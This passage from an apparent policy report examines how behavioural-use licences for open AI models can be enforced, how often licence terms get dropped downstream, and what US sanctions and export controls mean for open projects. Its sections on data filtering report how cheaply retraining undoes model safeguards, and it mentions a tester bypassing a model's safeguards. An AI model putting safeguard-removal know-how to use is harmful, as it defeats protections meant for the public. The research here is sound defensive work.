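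Trademark law protects customers from confusion about who made a product, but it doesn't let the owner control how the product is used. A company that runs the model on its own servers without showing anyone the name misleads nobody. Another company can avoid a claim by renaming the model or truthfully stating which model it started from. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), a company had copied a television series whose copyright had lapsed and sold it as its own. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as a false claim about the product's origin, partly because doing so would have revived control over work that anyone was free to copy. A company sued for renaming an uncopyrightable model would cite that case in its defense.

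### One model, three parties

Suppose the non-profit releases its model under a behavioural-use licence that bans use in law enforcement. A start-up accepts the licence on the official download page, fine-tunes the model, renames it and publishes it under the MIT licence, without the restrictions. A police contractor downloads the start-up's version and uses it to rank suspects, which is legal where the contractor works.

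The start-up agreed to the terms and broke them. If the non-profit owns a copyright in the weights, this is also infringement of the kind in *Jacobsen*, and a court could order the start-up to stop distributing the model and pay damages. If there is no copyright in the weights, the non-profit has only its contract claim. It could ask the court to order the start-up to take the model down or restore the terms, and perhaps to pay a small sum in compensation. The start-up would argue that copyright law preempts this claim because the duty concerns distributing copies, and in the Second Circuit it might well win.

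The non-profit could also challenge how the start-up advertised its version. In *Neo4j v. PureThink*, a dispute over database software, the defendants had removed from the software's licence a restriction on selling it, and promoted the result as free and open source. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order barring that advertising as false. However, that software had a copyright, and the plaintiff was a competitor losing customers. A non-profit that gives its model away would find it harder to show commercial injury.

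The contractor never agreed to anything, so there is no contract to enforce. Trademark does not help, since the model has a new name. The outcome depends almost entirely on copyright. If the non-profit holds copyright in the model, the start-up had no power to offer it under the MIT licence, and the contractor has been copying it without permission. Its good faith might reduce the damages, but a judge could still order the contractor to stop. If the non-profit holds no copyright, it can obtain nothing from the contractor, even after writing to explain the ban.

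The result would be different if the contractor had downloaded the model from the official page and clicked "accept". A copyright claim would probably fail under *MDY*, because ranking suspects is not copying. The contract claim would be the strongest in the example, because the contractor clearly agreed to a specific ban that has little to do with copyright. Such licences are therefore most enforceable against people who download from the official source and read the terms before accepting them, who are also the people most likely to comply anyway.

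If the start-up had properly passed on the restrictions in a contract with the contractor, it could have enforced them itself. But it might not want to sue a customer, in which case the non-profit would have to argue that it was a beneficiary of that contract. It would then face much the same question as the Conservancy in the Vizio case.

### Compliance without a lawsuit

Supporters of behavioural-use licences can accept much of the doubt about enforcement and still want one, because company lawyers take a licence seriously without waiting for a judgment, as IBM's did with the ban on evil. Baker Botts tells manufacturers to keep track of their open-source software and set up repeatable procedures for handling requests, even though the Vizio case is undecided. Buyers of technology companies also commonly ask the seller to warrant that it complies with its licences. A start-up that ignores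 the foundation's terms may then owe money to its new owner, whatever the foundation could win in court.

Henderson and Lemley accept that terms can work as a signal and may persuade corporate users. They cite the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan's finding that people feel bound by contracts even when the law would not enforce them. They also point out that Llama 3.2's licence forbids users to remove the model's safety measures, with no exception for researchers who want to test how well those measures work. This may deter conscientious researchers but will not stop criminals. The hypothetical non-profit could avoid most of this harm by adding an exception for research.

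Hosts can act without proving anything in court, since the start-up accepted the site's rules when it opened an account. American law also encourages sites to remove material when a copyright owner complains. Meta sent takedown notices in 2023 over unofficial copies of its first LLaMA model, then gave up as the copies multiplied and some uploaders contested the notices. If an uploader contests a notice, the site generally restores the file within 14 business days unless the complainant sues. A foundation unsure whether it owns a copyright would then have to drop the matter or bring the test case it had hoped to avoid.

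Part of the licence's influence comes from uncertainty about how a lawsuit to enforce it would end. If a foundation sued and lost, compliance departments across the country would learn that they could ignore the terms. That risk may explain the lack of lawsuits better than their expense does, since large developers can easily afford lawyers. Because the licence's influence depends partly on this uncertainty, measurements of how people behave now may not predict what they would do after a ruling.

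### What would settle the question

An appeals court ruling on whether weights have a human author would do the most to settle whether usage policies are enforceable. The non-profit could seek one without first finding someone who broke the licence. It could apply to register its weights at the Copyright Office and, if refused, ask a federal court to review the decision, as Stephen Thaler did for a picture his machine made. A final ruling against authorship would free people like the police contractor from the licence. A ruling in favour would give the non-profit a claim against anyone who distributed the model without the licence terms, but it would still be unclear whether a court would extend *MDY* from computer games to AI models.

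If weights turn out to have no author, courts will have to decide whether copyright law pre-empts a contract that restricts their use. Appeals courts disagree on this, and only the Supreme Court can resolve the disagreement, but it declined to hear Genius's case in 2023. Even if such contracts are valid, they would not bind people who never accepted them. A verdict in the Vizio case would help least, because a trial court's decision does not bind other courts, though a ruling on appeal would have more authority.

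A legislature could make it less important whether courts enforce a usage policy by putting the policy's rules into statute. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to include a licence term that preserves a model's ability to mark its output as machine-made. A provider that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the Act then requires the licensee to stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley doubt that the licence term would hold up in court, but the duty to stop comes from the statute, so it need not depend on anyone owning the weights. Lawmakers could support other usage rules in the same way, within the constitutional limits on regulating speech.

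## Whether project rules survive release

Researchers can estimate how often people pass on the restrictions in a behavioural-use licence, because Hugging Face and GitHub display whatever licence a publisher declares.

### Licence labels in derived models and applications

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) selected 9,112 popular models from the records of 1.6 million on Hugging Face and searched GitHub for Python programs that named them. They then analysed each program's structure to confirm that it ran the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment. This gave them about 136,000 projects, and they used a scanner to read the licence files.

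Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 35.5% broke the team's compatibility rules. Most of these conflicts were between a model under an AI-specific licence, such as RAIL or Llama's, and a project under a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the projects that used such a model had the same type of licence.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Under the rules in the European Union's licensing tool, the rate falls to 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues' rate is higher because they added a duty, common in AI-specific licences, to include the original terms with any application. But many of these programs probably contain no weights and only name a model, which the user's computer downloads from Hugging Face under the original licence. A programmer who puts the MIT licence on such a program is licensing only her own code. The model's restrictions still apply to the user, as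 far as they apply to anyone, but nothing in the program has to mention them. The figures are therefore better evidence that users don't see the restrictions than that programmers break them.

The same group later traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Trust the Label*). In the 87,639 chains with declared licences at all three points, AI-specific licences carried over from dataset to model 55.8% of the time, but from model to application only 4.2% of the time. Of the 321 applications built on StarCoder that had a known licence, 314 dropped the code-writing model's AI-specific licence. Permissive licences lasted from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases.

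Licence labels change less often when someone retrains a model and publishes the result on Hugging Face. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 320,065 links between a parent model and one derived from it, and found a different licence in 15% of them. The changes ran mostly from restrictive to permissive. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires publishers to pass on its terms, but those who replaced it most often chose Apache or MIT. The other 85% is weak evidence that restrictions survive, because Apache and MIT dominate the site and many parent models had no restrictions to lose.

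Dropped labels may affect more people in future. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that licences with acceptable-use rules have been replacing unrestricted ones on Hugging Face, measured by downloads.

These studies track labels, so they cannot show whether anyone used a model for a banned purpose. They also miss private software, terms in sellers' contracts, and companies that chose another model after their lawyers read the licence. The dataset figures cover a small and perhaps unusual group, since only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data.

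A missing label may also reflect neglect rather than defiance. Jewitt and colleagues cite their own earlier audit, in which more than 96% of permissively labelled models and datasets lacked the full licence text their licences require. Including that text takes almost no effort, so neglect probably explains much of the loss.

### What model creators do

For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 creators in the United States who retrain existing image models and share the results on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face, or in groups on the chat service Discord. Seventeen had other full-time jobs and made models as a hobby. During the interviews, which lasted 75 to 90 minutes, the researchers showed them a guideline based on Civitai's safety rules and asked how they would follow it.

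Twelve of the 19 creators wanted sites to ban models capable of serious harm, such as those that produce sexual images of children. Seven objected to strict rules, mainly because they could not be sure that their own models were safe. They didn't know exactly what the original model had learned, and after releasing their models they could not see what users did with them. One creator had come across pornographic images that people had made with his model against his wishes. Another, who makes football memes, feared that a ban on depicting real people would also prohibit harmless jokes.

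Creators' own communities influenced their work more. Seventeen creators relied on a community, usually on Discord, for testing and advice, and several put its rules above the marketplace's. Those rules mostly protect members from each other. Someone who copies another member's model without credit can lose their membership, and one participant called being flagged by the community a step "that nobody is ready to take". But the communities did not strictly enforce the marketplaces' bans on explicit harm unless the harm directly affected a member.

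Peer pressure of this kind works well for rules about credit, because the person wronged is in the group and can complain. It does little for people outside the group, such as the asylum seekers whom BLOOM's licence is meant to protect.

Nineteen volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are. All of them made images and 15 were men, and people who agree to discuss responsible development with a researcher may be more careful than most. A company that has lawyers and builds products on language models might behave quite differently.

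### What hosting sites remove

Hosting sites can act against people who ignore both the licence and their peers. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) compared the policies of seven sites that host image models. All seven, including Hugging Face and Civitai, prohibit or restrict deepfakes of real people, hateful or extremist content, and infringement of intellectual property. They differ on other subjects, including how much sexual content they allow.

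In 2022 Hugging Face also disabled access to GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from an abusive section of the forum 4chan. Hugging Face cited possible misuse for harassment, hate speech and spam, but copies remained available elsewhere.

Copyright complaints can also lead to removal. Jewitt and colleagues recount how, in 2023, a Danish rights holders' group forced the withdrawal of Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library. Developers had already trained models on it, and the withdrawal did not change those models.

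A model that one site bans often stays available on another. Wang and colleagues searched eight sites and found 23,947 image models whose descriptions advertised a purpose prohibited or restricted by at least one of the sites' seven content policies. They counted each version and copy separately. About 41% had copies on other sites, and 12% were still accessible after their original site had banned them, mainly on CivArchive, a catalogue that publishes no content policy and links to files stored elsewhere. Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, and the next day a large number of these models moved to CivArchive.

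A ban may still cut downloads sharply, since most people get models from the main sites. The total also overstates the danger, because about three-quarters of the models were for sexual or nude images, many of them legal and allowed by their host site.

The larger difficulty for the hypothetical non-profit is that a host enforces its own policy. The host has little reason to remove a lawful police tool built on the non-profit's model unless the non-profit complains that the publisher broke the licence, and even then the host may choose not to act.

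### Leaving knowledge out of the model

A project can also build a rule into the model, although later training can weaken refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning hazardous knowledge by filtering the training data. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They used fairly harmless weapons-related biology as a stand-in for knowledge too dangerous to test.

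They proceeded as follows:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. A program searched every training document for those terms. It passed the documents with too few matches, which made up more than 90% of the total.
3. Under the strong filter, the team discarded all the remaining documents. Under a weaker one, a small classifier reread the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored those it judged harmless.
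4. The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, using 550 billion tokens for each.

The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general tests but did much worse on questions about hazardous biology. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original four-choice biology test, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also ran a version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

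The team then retrained the models on the missing biology. The safeguards that developers usually add after the main training tend to fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles, as a harmless user might do, restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid a post-training safeguard that the team had included for comparison.

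Filtered models could still find an answer when the researchers put a scientific abstract containing it in the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine may not need to know the material. Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, helped prevent models from using supplied text this way. But nothing the team tried held up when testers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

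Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text, and found that these were not consistently harder to retrain for harm than unfiltered ones. They suspect that insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no precise facts, so a model can learn to do it from almost any data. It is hard to tell whether the Open Model Initiative's ban on images of children would work more like filtering knowledge or filtering behaviour.

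The experiment also used little training data by current standards. The hypothetical non-profit's model is about the same size but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 27 times as many. If its filter missed the same share of hazardous documents, 27 times as much hazardous text would remain in its training data. If the project is fully open, it also has to decide whether to publish the documents it removed. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but withheld the documents they had filtered out.

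### Later tests of filtering

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, although it was far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable data. Getting the data may be harder, since the documents that O'Brien and colleagues used belong to a collection of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make.

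Maiwald and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of text, leaving out viral proteins. This filtering made the larger models clearly worse at predictions about viral proteins, but they stayed about as good on others. Retraining on the missing sequences, most of which are public, restored the lost performance for under $80 even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might last longer in much bigger models, but the team concluded that it is not a robust safeguard by itself.

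Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares filtering with "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge after training. In its models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, the effects of filtering lasted longer, and this advantage grew with model size.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and trained the model to be worse at the unwanted subject, in this case medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical text, which made the model worse at predicting it. In their largest model, with about a billion parameters, filtering alone withstood only 100,000 tokens of medical retraining. Filtering with the extra steps withstood 2.1 million, about 20 times as many, but that is still only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model.

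The difference between 100,000 tokens and the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* is probably due largely to what each team measured. Glarou and Jaggi counted the filter as undone when the model predicted medical prose as well as an unfiltered model did, which a model can partly achieve by picking up the style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) retested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models and concluded that removing information does not by itself guarantee resistance to retraining.

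### Licence terms and data filters compared

Filters tend to outlast licence restrictions, because a filter keeps working until someone deliberately undoes it, while a restriction is often lost unless someone makes the effort to pass it on.

| | Licence term | Data filter |
|---|---|---|
| What it can restrict | Any use the drafters can describe | Knowledge found in a small, identifiable part of the data |
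| After ordinary copying or retraining | The label often disappears, especially in applications | The knowledge stays missing, on the evidence so far |
| What it takes to remove | Publishing the model without the terms | Suitable data, some skill and a modest computing bill |
| Effect on legitimate users | The licensor can grant exceptions | They lose the knowledge too |

Filters therefore work better against careless users, and they work even on people who have never heard of the rule. Neither method would delay a determined and well-prepared person for long. But most rules that projects want cannot be turned into filters. A model uses the same general language skills to rank suspects for the police as to sort customer complaints for a shop, so no filter could enforce BLOOM's ban on police use. To enforce such rules, projects can rely only on the licence, the host's cooperation and any support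 from a court.

None of these studies followed both kinds of rule in the same model. To find out which lasts longer, a project could filter its training data and release the model in two versions, one under the Apache licence and one under a behavioural-use licence. A year or two later, researchers could ask the most popular derived models the original factual questions to see whether the missing knowledge had returned. They could also pay independent testers to undo the filter and record the full cost, including finding the data. If undoing the filter cost a few hundred dollars, it would stop only casual misuse, but at $100,000 most individuals could not afford to undo it.

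Labels are weak evidence of conduct, so researchers need a different test of the licence. They would have to check whether products that contain the weights also come with the terms, ask companies that rejected the restricted version why, and compare how people use the two versions. If police forces used both equally often, the ban on police use would have failed, even if many derived models still displayed the licence.

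## How United States law reaches a foundation

A foundation can do little to make strangers follow its rules, but the government of its home country can give it orders. For the hypothetical Delaware non-profit, the most important federal laws are sanctions, which restrict whom it may deal with, and export controls, which restrict what it may send to foreigners.

### Two separate systems

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs sanctions programmes that forbid Americans to deal with certain governments, regions, companies and people. It lists many of these companies and people as "Specially Designated Nationals". The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025) explains that a forbidden dealing can be a service, a contract or a transfer of intellectual property, even if no money changes hands, and that many sanctions apply even to work done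 in public. Civil liability is strict, so a foundation can break the law without knowing that a contributor works for a listed company. In 2025 the civil fine could reach about $378,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation.

A company also counts as sanctioned if listed parties own at least half of it, directly or indirectly, even if it is not listed itself. Suppose a listed bank owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of a chip designer. OFAC treats the chip designer as sanctioned, even though the bank's effective share is only 25%. The non-profit would have to trace both levels of ownership before making one of the designer's engineers a maintainer.

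The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets export controls under the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and technology. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export", unless the person is a permanent resident.

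BIS keeps its own list of restricted companies, the Entity List. In March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has released models under OpenMDW. The Entity List restricts only items covered by the export rules, which exclude most published technology. The non-profit can therefore discuss public code with the academy's engineers, but it would generally need a licence to send them an unreleased model. If OFAC listed the academy, even that discussion could be illegal.

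### The Linux kernel removals

The best-known conflict between sanctions and an open-source project began in October 2024, when Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, removed more than ten Russian developers from the file that lists the maintainers of each part of the kernel. They lost their roles as maintainers, but their code stayed. It's FOSS's *No Russians in my Kernel! Geopolitics Reaches Linux Project* reproduces his explanation. He cited only "various compliance requirements" and offered to take people back if they supplied "sufficient documentation", but did not say which law applied or which documents he needed.

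Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, refused to reverse the change. He blamed Russian trolls for the protests, pointed to the sanctions against Russia, and added, "I'm Finnish. Did you think I'd be *supporting* Russian aggression?" This made it harder to tell whether he was obeying a law or expressing a political view. A day later another maintainer, James Bottomley, published a summary of the lawyers' advice. Under that advice, anyone whose company was on OFAC's list, subject to a sanctions programme, or owned or controlled by a listed company could not be a maintainer, and the project would face restrictions on collaborating with them.

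The legal test was therefore a person's employer, but the project removed people first and invited them to show afterwards that they did not work for a company on the sanctions list. It's FOSS thought it impossible for a Russian to convince the US government of that. This seems too pessimistic for someone with an ordinary job at a company not on the list, though a volunteer with no employer would have little evidence to offer.

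Many people attributed the removals to Executive Order 14071, which the US government had extended to software development a month earlier. Sanders (2024), in *Linux banned Russian contributors*, rejects this explanation on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy. The order stops Americans from supplying certain services to Russians, but the maintainers were Russians contributing work to an American project. He suspects that the order only prompted the Linux Foundation's lawyers to review all the older sanctions.

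Sanders calls the removals "defensible" because checking each person against several overlapping programmes takes a lot of work, and the kernel project could manage with people suspended in the meantime. He still thinks they were unnecessary. In his view, none of the sanctions on Russia stops Russians from contributing to American projects under the GPL, and rejecting good code does not weaken the Russian government. He did not recommend similar removals for the Conservancy's own projects.

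The Linux Foundation published its guidance in January 2025, three months after the removals. It is less worried about receiving code than about helping the person who sent it. Congress exempted "informational materials" from most sanctions, and OFAC appears to treat existing source code as such material. Under the guidance:

- A maintainer may accept an unsolicited patch from a listed company's engineer, and may improve it alone, but should not discuss improvements with the engineer.
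- A patch that makes the listed company's own products work, such as a driver for its processor, is probably a problem even if it arrives unasked.
- Sending the same patch through a friend or an anonymous account does not help.
- A project cannot sign a contributor licence agreement with a listed party, because that is a contract about intellectual property.

This guidance partly answers Sanders. Maintainers mostly review other people's changes and answer their questions, so work flows in both directions. Removing a listed company's employee from that role is easier to justify than refusing their patches. The two organisations also disagree less than the public quarrel suggested, since both would accept a Russian volunteer with no sanctioned employer. Sanders would let such a person continue unless a problem emerged, whereas the kernel's leaders suspended people until they had checked.

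The Linux Foundation complains that OFAC has never clearly explained how sanctions apply to open-source work. OFAC came closest with Tornado Cash, open-source software that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, and GitHub took down the code. The next month OFAC explained that Americans could still copy, publish and teach the code if they did not use it for a prohibited transaction. In November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that OFAC could not sanction the self-running programs at the centre of the service, because nobody could own them. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025. Similar reasoning might protect published weights from sanctions, but it would not protect a foundation's bank account and contracts.

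### Published and unpublished weights

Export rules are more lenient toward public work. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the regulations once it "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. When the non-profit puts its weights online under the Apache licence, people in France and China can download them without anyone needing an export licence.

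Other kinds of release are less certain to qualify. A behavioural-use licence probably does not restrict dissemination, because anyone may still share the model, but it makes distributors pass on its terms, and a strict official might call that a restriction. A project that chooses such a licence therefore takes a small additional risk. Vetted downloads, which Özcan and colleagues recommend for risky models, would probably not qualify because only approved people can obtain the weights. A foundation that vets downloads would therefore probably have more export rules to follow than one that gives the model to everyone.

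Commerce can also change the exclusion because it is a regulation, whereas Congress wrote the information exemption for sanctions into statute. Commerce has already made two exceptions, for some encryption software and for files that let a machine produce a gun. The second grew out of a dispute that began in 2013, when the State Department ordered a Texas group to take down its plans for a 3D-printed pistol after people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times. A similar exception for model weights would affect only later releases.

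BIS has tried to control model weights directly once, in the AI Diffusion Rule it published in January 2025. The rule's abstract in the Federal Register describes a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The rule set a threshold of 10^26 training operations. It exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one. BIS reasoned that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks at that time, so it could still decide to control open weights later.

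The hypothetical model used 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/139 of the threshold. The non-profit would have to spend about $139 million on computing to reach the threshold, under the same assumptions about chips and prices.

In May 2025 BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, and many people assumed it was no longer in force. But a year later a decision by Congress's audit office, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), found that the rule was still legally in force because Commerce had not completed the steps to repeal it. The law firm Pillsbury warned holders of covered weights that the government has five years to bring a case, so a later administration could have punished exports made in the meantime. Commerce formally repealed the rule late in 2026, according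 to an investment newsletter, Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

### The June 2026 directive

Even without a rule on weights, Commerce can control a particular model by writing to its developer. On 12 June 2026 the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

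The government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards that a tester, reportedly Amazon, had found. Rozenshtein (2026) gives two accounts of the flaw in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

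Commerce cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military-intelligence service will get an item. That regulation names countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

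Commerce eased the order on 26 June by letting certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 and exempting their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

Most legal criticism of the directive would not help an open project. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question into a hosted model never receives its weights or code, so the developer has probably not released any technology to them. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. But an open project gives users the weights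 themselves. Rozenshtein considers weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls, and the Harvard article says that access to them is probably a release of technology.

The procedure should worry a small foundation more, because the letter took effect at once and without public notice. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter as they do licence applications, and that no such review was required. S&P Global (2026) also reports that when a congressman asked what would make the next developer cooperate with the government's voluntary testing scheme, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

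Four members of Congress from both parties had already asked what standard the Commerce Department was applying. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether open-weight models with the same abilities were still in unrestricted use. If such models were, the directive took a tool away from Anthropic's customers without keeping the ability from anyone else.

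Whether such a letter could stop the non-profit from publishing depends on timing. After release, the publication exclusion takes the weights outside the export rules, so the military-intelligence regulation, which covers only items under those rules, no longer applies to them. Before release, the weights are private, and the government could argue that posting them is an export to every country at once. The non-profit could reply that posting them is what makes them published. The words "has been made available" slightly favour the government, but Commerce has not traditionally required permission to publish unclassified technology. If a letter arrived between the end of training and the planned release, a board with one part-time lawyer would probably obey it.

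### Which acts are exposed

For a model as small as the hypothetical one, the present position is roughly as follows.

| What the non-profit does | Sanctions | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the final weights for anyone to download | Probably exempt as information, though OFAC has not ruled on weights | Excluded once public |
| Accepts an unsolicited patch from a listed company's engineer | Usually exempt if nobody helps the engineer | Public code is excluded |
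| Discusses the patch with that engineer | Probably forbidden | Allowed if everything discussed is public |
| Sends an unreleased version to a contributor in France | Allowed unless the contributor or their employer is sanctioned | An export, but no licence needed at present |
| Sends it to the Beijing Academy of AI | Allowed unless OFAC sanctions the academy | Licence needed unless the research exclusion applies |
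| Lets only vetted researchers download the weights | Must check each recipient | Probably not "published", so the rules apply |

The research exclusion could exempt much of the work done before release from the export rules. The Code of Federal Regulations section *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023) places such technology outside those rules if the researchers intend to publish it. A university team that plans to publish everything and shares a half-trained model with a colleague in Paris fits this description well.

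A project with a strict release test fits it less well. If the board has promised to withhold a model that fails, an official could ask whether the project intends to publish it. While testing continues, the weights are also private, and giving them to foreign testers is an export. The non-profit could avoid the problem by publishing every intermediate version during training, as some fully open projects do, but then strangers would have the model before anyone had tested it.

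The safest course is to write down the intention to publish before training starts, record who receives unreleased versions, and check their names against both lists. This is manageable for twenty testers with known employers but much harder on a public chat server where contributors use pseudonyms, so the project should not share unreleased weights there.

### What limits training itself

American law does not require a licence to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Export rules affect training mainly through the supply of chips. Since November 2026 they have also included a licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes.

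Copyright in the training data is a more immediate danger for the non-profit. In 2025 a federal judge held that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic, the defendant, then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. If the non-profit had trained on Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books, and every book had a timely registered copyright, the minimum statutory damages of $750 per book would total about $147 million. A fully open project also discloses its training data, which plaintiffs could use as evidence.

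The new state laws on advanced AI would hardly affect the non-profit. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. They must publish a report when they release the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a safety framework.

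New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, a trade publication, developers will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours and could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law also requires independent audits from 2028.

The revenue test matters for projects inside larger foundations. A directed fund has no legal personality, so a regulator would probably look at its host's revenue. The Linux Foundation takes in roughly $300 million a year, which is below the threshold, though not hugely so. However, few foundations could afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

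California's lesser-known AB 2013 has no size threshold. It requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians, even free of charge, to publish a summary of their training data. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists it among the rules in force since January 2026. A fully open project has already published most of what the summary requires, but a project that releases only weights would have to disclose more than it planned to, unless a court strikes down the requirement. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn that such mandates may violate the constitutional protection against compelled speech, and they treat California as an early test.

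Congress might go further. In early December 2026 the newsletter Transformer compared three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

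None of these is law, and their effect on the non-profit would depend on which models they cover. The liability provision would burden an open project most, because the non-profit might have to pay for harm caused by a copy it has never seen, possibly one that someone else had retrained. A fair version would limit a developer's liability to faults present at release.

### Pressure through money

The government can also influence a foundation without ordering it to do anything. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation, a US non-profit that looks after the Python programming language, withdrew its proposal for a $1.5 million National Science Foundation grant. The grant would have paid for two years of work to protect Python's public library of packages from malicious code. The foundation said it would have had to affirm that it ran no programmes promoting diversity, equity and inclusion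 in violation of federal anti-discrimination law. The condition covered all its activities, and the government could have demanded back money already spent.

The grant would have been the largest ever for the foundation, which had about 14 employees and an annual budget of around $5 million. Its mission includes support for a diverse community of programmers, and its board voted unanimously to withdraw. In January 2026 Anthropic pledged the same amount over two years. The foundation stayed independent of the government, but a large AI company is now one of its main funders.

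The Python Software Foundation could refuse the money because it did not yet rely on it. A project that trains models might have less choice. In August 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes fully open models, received $75 million from the National Science Foundation and $77 million in support from Nvidia for further models and research. If the institute depended on such a grant for its computing power, it would find it very hard to refuse a new condition halfway through a training run.

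The government can also use its contracts to put pressure on a developer. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which effectively barred federal agencies and their contractors from doing business with it. In August 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). A foundation whose usage policy bans military use could cite this ruling if the government punished it for the policy, but it would have more trouble challenging an agency that quietly chose another model.

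### The First Amendment defence

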